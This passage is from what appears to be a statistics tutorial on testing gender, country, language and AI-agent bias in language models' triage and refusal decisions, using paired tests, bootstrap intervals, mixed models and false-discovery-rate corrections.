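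| **A flips against the man** | 0 | 4 | 26 |

Model A has 60 flips against women and 30 against men, a ratio of 2.0 and a net difference of 3 points. Model B has 44 and 36, a ratio of 1.2 and a net difference of 0.8 points. An unpaired chi-square test comparing the two ratios gives 2.4 (p = 0.12), so by that test the models might well lean equally.

The paired scores show a difference between the models. On 66 vignettes, both models flip against the same patient, so the subtraction gives zero. Only 36 vignettes have a nonzero score: 26 with +1, eight with −1 and two with +2, for a total of 22. The sign-flip test described earlier, a kind of permutation test, here swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen vignettes. These swaps give a total of at least 22 in either direction only about 0.08% of the time (p = 0.0008).

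Researchers can use McNemar's test only if they keep each model's answer to each vignette under a label that both models share. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning and tool use, the researchers saved the individual outcomes for each condition but didn't link them across conditions, so they couldn't use McNemar's test or paired permutation tests.

### Resampling vignettes for both models at once

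A permutation test gives a p-value but no confidence interval. To get one, a computer can draw 1,000 vignettes at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping both models' scores on each vignette together. It calculates the gap in net differences for that sample, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. In the example, the gap is 2.2 points and the interval is about 0.9 to 3.5. The unpaired formula gives −0.3 to 4.7.

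To get an interval for the ratio of ratios from the same samples, the computer counts b and c for both models in each sample and divides one model's directional ratio by the other's. In the example, the ratio of ratios is 1.6, with an interval of about 1.2 to 2.2. The unpaired formula gives 0.9 to 3.0. With very few flips, some samples will have a zero in a denominator, so the gap in net differences is the safer choice.

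Resampling also suits the ratio better than permutation does. Permutation would randomly exchange the scores of Nemotron and Mistral, giving both models a flip rate of about 28%, halfway between their real rates. Mistral would then have too many flips and Nemotron too few, so the ratios would vary by the wrong amount.

Young and Matthews already resampled vignettes 10,000 times to calculate the interval for each model's ratio. Drawing the same vignettes for both models in a comparison would produce paired intervals without querying the models again. Martorell and colleagues resample this way for several of their measures, keeping each request together with every model's answers to all its versions. If several vignettes come from one template, each resample should draw whole templates.

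### Mixed models for repeated runs

When researchers run each version of a vignette many times, they can average the scores within each vignette and use the same methods. Another option is a mixed model, a regression that lets vignettes differ from one another. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a referral = vignette + model + swap + swap × model

The vignette term allows for some patients being more likely to be referred than others. The model term allows for one language model referring more patients overall. The swap term is the effect of describing the patient as a woman. The last term, the interaction, is the difference in that effect between the two language models, so testing it against zero tests whether they differ in direction.

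The regression also has to let the effect of the swap vary between vignettes, so that repeated runs of one case don't count as separate cases.

The interaction compares shifts in log-odds, not the number of women who lose a referral. As in the margin model, two language models with the same shift can have different net differences if one has near-even odds of referral on more of the vignettes.

### When models lean in opposite directions

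Averaging the direction index over many models can hide bias, because a lean against women in one model cancels a lean against men in another. Researchers who want to know whether models lean at all, in whichever direction, can drop the sign and average the absolute index, |b − c|/(b + c). But flips rarely split exactly evenly, so this number is above zero even if no model leans. With m flips and no lean, its average is about

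√(2/(πm))

or 0.18 with 20 flips and 0.04 with 400. A model with five flips, like the most sensitive one in Basu and Chakraborty's audit, would average 0.375. Ranking models by the absolute index would therefore tend to put those with the fewest flips at the top.

Martorell and colleagues calculate each model's absolute index, subtract the average expected by chance for that number of flips, and test whether the remainder is above zero across models. They separately test for a direction that the models share. Run-to-run noise doesn't bias either test towards finding a lean.

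*PowerBench* has 576 requests that would shift power and 192 control requests that wouldn't, but that a cautious model might still refuse. In one experiment, the user and the party affected by the request came from opposite sides of the US-China rivalry, and the researchers then swapped their countries. An automated judge decided which answers were refusals. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of 60 test cases.

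The table shows both kinds of result, with 95% intervals in brackets. An odds ratio below 1 means models refused less often when the affected party was on the US side.

| Request | Absolute index above chance | Odds ratio (shared direction) |
|---|---|---|
| User gains power, nobody loses | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.12) | 1.18 (1.01 to 1.37) |
| Other party loses power, user doesn't gain | 0.14 (0.07 to 0.22) | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.95) |
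| User takes power from the other party | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) | 0.88 (0.77 to 1.01) |
| Control | 0.01 (−0.06 to 0.08) | 1.07 (0.97 to 1.18) |

For requests to take power from someone, the absolute index is clearly above chance, but the shared direction is not significant. Individual models lean, but either they don't all lean the same way or the shared lean is too small to detect. As a check, the researchers also swapped pairs of neutral countries, using different countries in each request so that no consistent lean was possible. Over all the power-shifting requests, the corrected index was −0.004, close to the zero expected from a sound correction.

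The correction works when there is no lean, but it subtracts too much when there is one. All the power-shifting requests together produced an average of 134 flips (changed verdicts) per model, and the control produced 37. If a model's true direction index were 0.20, the corrected value would average about 0.13 with 134 flips but only 0.09 with 37. Martorell and colleagues point out this problem and compare each kind of request with the control separately, since the numbers of flips are then closer. The excess was still larger than in the control for the two kinds of request in which the other party loses power.

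The squared index is easier to correct when comparing models with very different numbers of flips. If the flips are independent, the average of (χ² − 1)/(m − 1) equals the square of the true index for any number of flips m above 1. Here χ² is McNemar's chi-square without the continuity correction. This estimate can be negative for a single model, which means that the flips split more evenly than they usually would by chance.

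In another experiment, the user claimed to be an AI agent, and 23 of the 24 models leaned against the agent overall. On power-shifting requests, 71% to 76% of the verdicts that changed were refusals of the agent, depending on the kind of request. The signed average loses little information when most models lean the same way, as they did here.

The language of the request had the opposite pattern. Martorell and colleagues translated the requests into seven other languages and excluded two models whose Swahili answers were unusable. Averaged over the other 22, refusal rates for the eight languages differed by at most 5 percentage points for any kind of request. But individual models differed much more:

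| Model | Least refused language | Most refused language |
|---|---|---|
| ling-3.0-flash | French, 6.1% | Swahili, 26.0% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | English, 11.8% | French, 27.6% |
| hy3 | German, 5.0% | English, 19.8% |
| minimax-m3 | Swahili, 19.6% | Chinese, 35.1% |

Refusal rates would differ somewhat between languages by chance alone, so these ranges also need a correction. For each request, the researchers shuffled each model's eight verdicts among the languages, then measured the range again. The real range was significantly larger than the shuffled ones for 20 of the 22 models. But the models' rankings of the languages barely agreed, with average rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.13 depending on the developers' countries.

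The biases therefore largely cancel on average, but that doesn't help someone who uses only one model. A person who writes to ling-3.0-flash in Swahili gets about four times as many refusals as one who writes in French. The average also depends on how researchers weight the models. When Martorell and colleagues weighted them by their use on OpenRouter, gpt-5.6-luna alone had 40% of the weight. Under this weighting, models seemed to refuse to help with power grabs more often in Hindi than in English, but the difference was no longer significant without gpt-5.6-luna.

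### Many pairs of models

Five models make 10 pairs and 24 models make 276. A Bonferroni correction for 276 tests requires a p-value below 0.0002, so it would miss many real differences. Martorell and colleagues mostly avoid pairwise tests by treating the models as a sample and asking what is true of them on average.

When they run several related tests, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/N, the second with 2 × 0.05/N and so on. The last p-value that falls below its threshold counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. Applied to the ten differences in ratio in the triage study, this method would make nine significant, all except the difference between Nemotron and Mistral. Only six were significant under the Bonferroni correction that Young and Matthews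 used for all 20 of their tests.

The ten comparisons share models, however, so they are not independent. DeepSeek appears in four of them, and if its ratio were too high by chance, all four differences would be affected. Researchers who mainly want to know whether one model is worse than the rest can specify only that model's four comparisons in advance and correct for four tests.

### Correlations over a handful of models

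Five models are too few to show reliably whether models that flip more also lean more, so this comparison is a poor substitute for the pairwise tests. In the triage study, the rank correlation between the flip rate and the net difference is −0.6. This is weak evidence that models with more flips lean less against women, because 35% of the 120 possible rankings of five models would give a correlation at least this strong in one direction or the other. Only a perfect correlation would be significant at the 5% level.

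With 24 models, an ordinary correlation of −0.6 would be statistically significant, but its 95% interval would still run from about −0.8 to −0.3. Models from one developer may also share training data and methods, so 24 models can amount to fewer than 24 independent cases.

Martorell and colleagues found that the bias against AI agents on power-shifting requests grew with a model's capability, measured by its accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks. This relationship was significant in their mixed model (p = 0.010 after correction), including when they allowed for the small number of models (p = 0.021). But when every model counted equally, the rank correlation between capability and the direction index was not significant for any kind of request. They concluded that the relationship comes mainly from the models with many changed verdicts. On control requests, the bias was not significantly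 related to capability, but a direct test found no significant difference between the slopes for power-shifting and control requests (p = 0.094).
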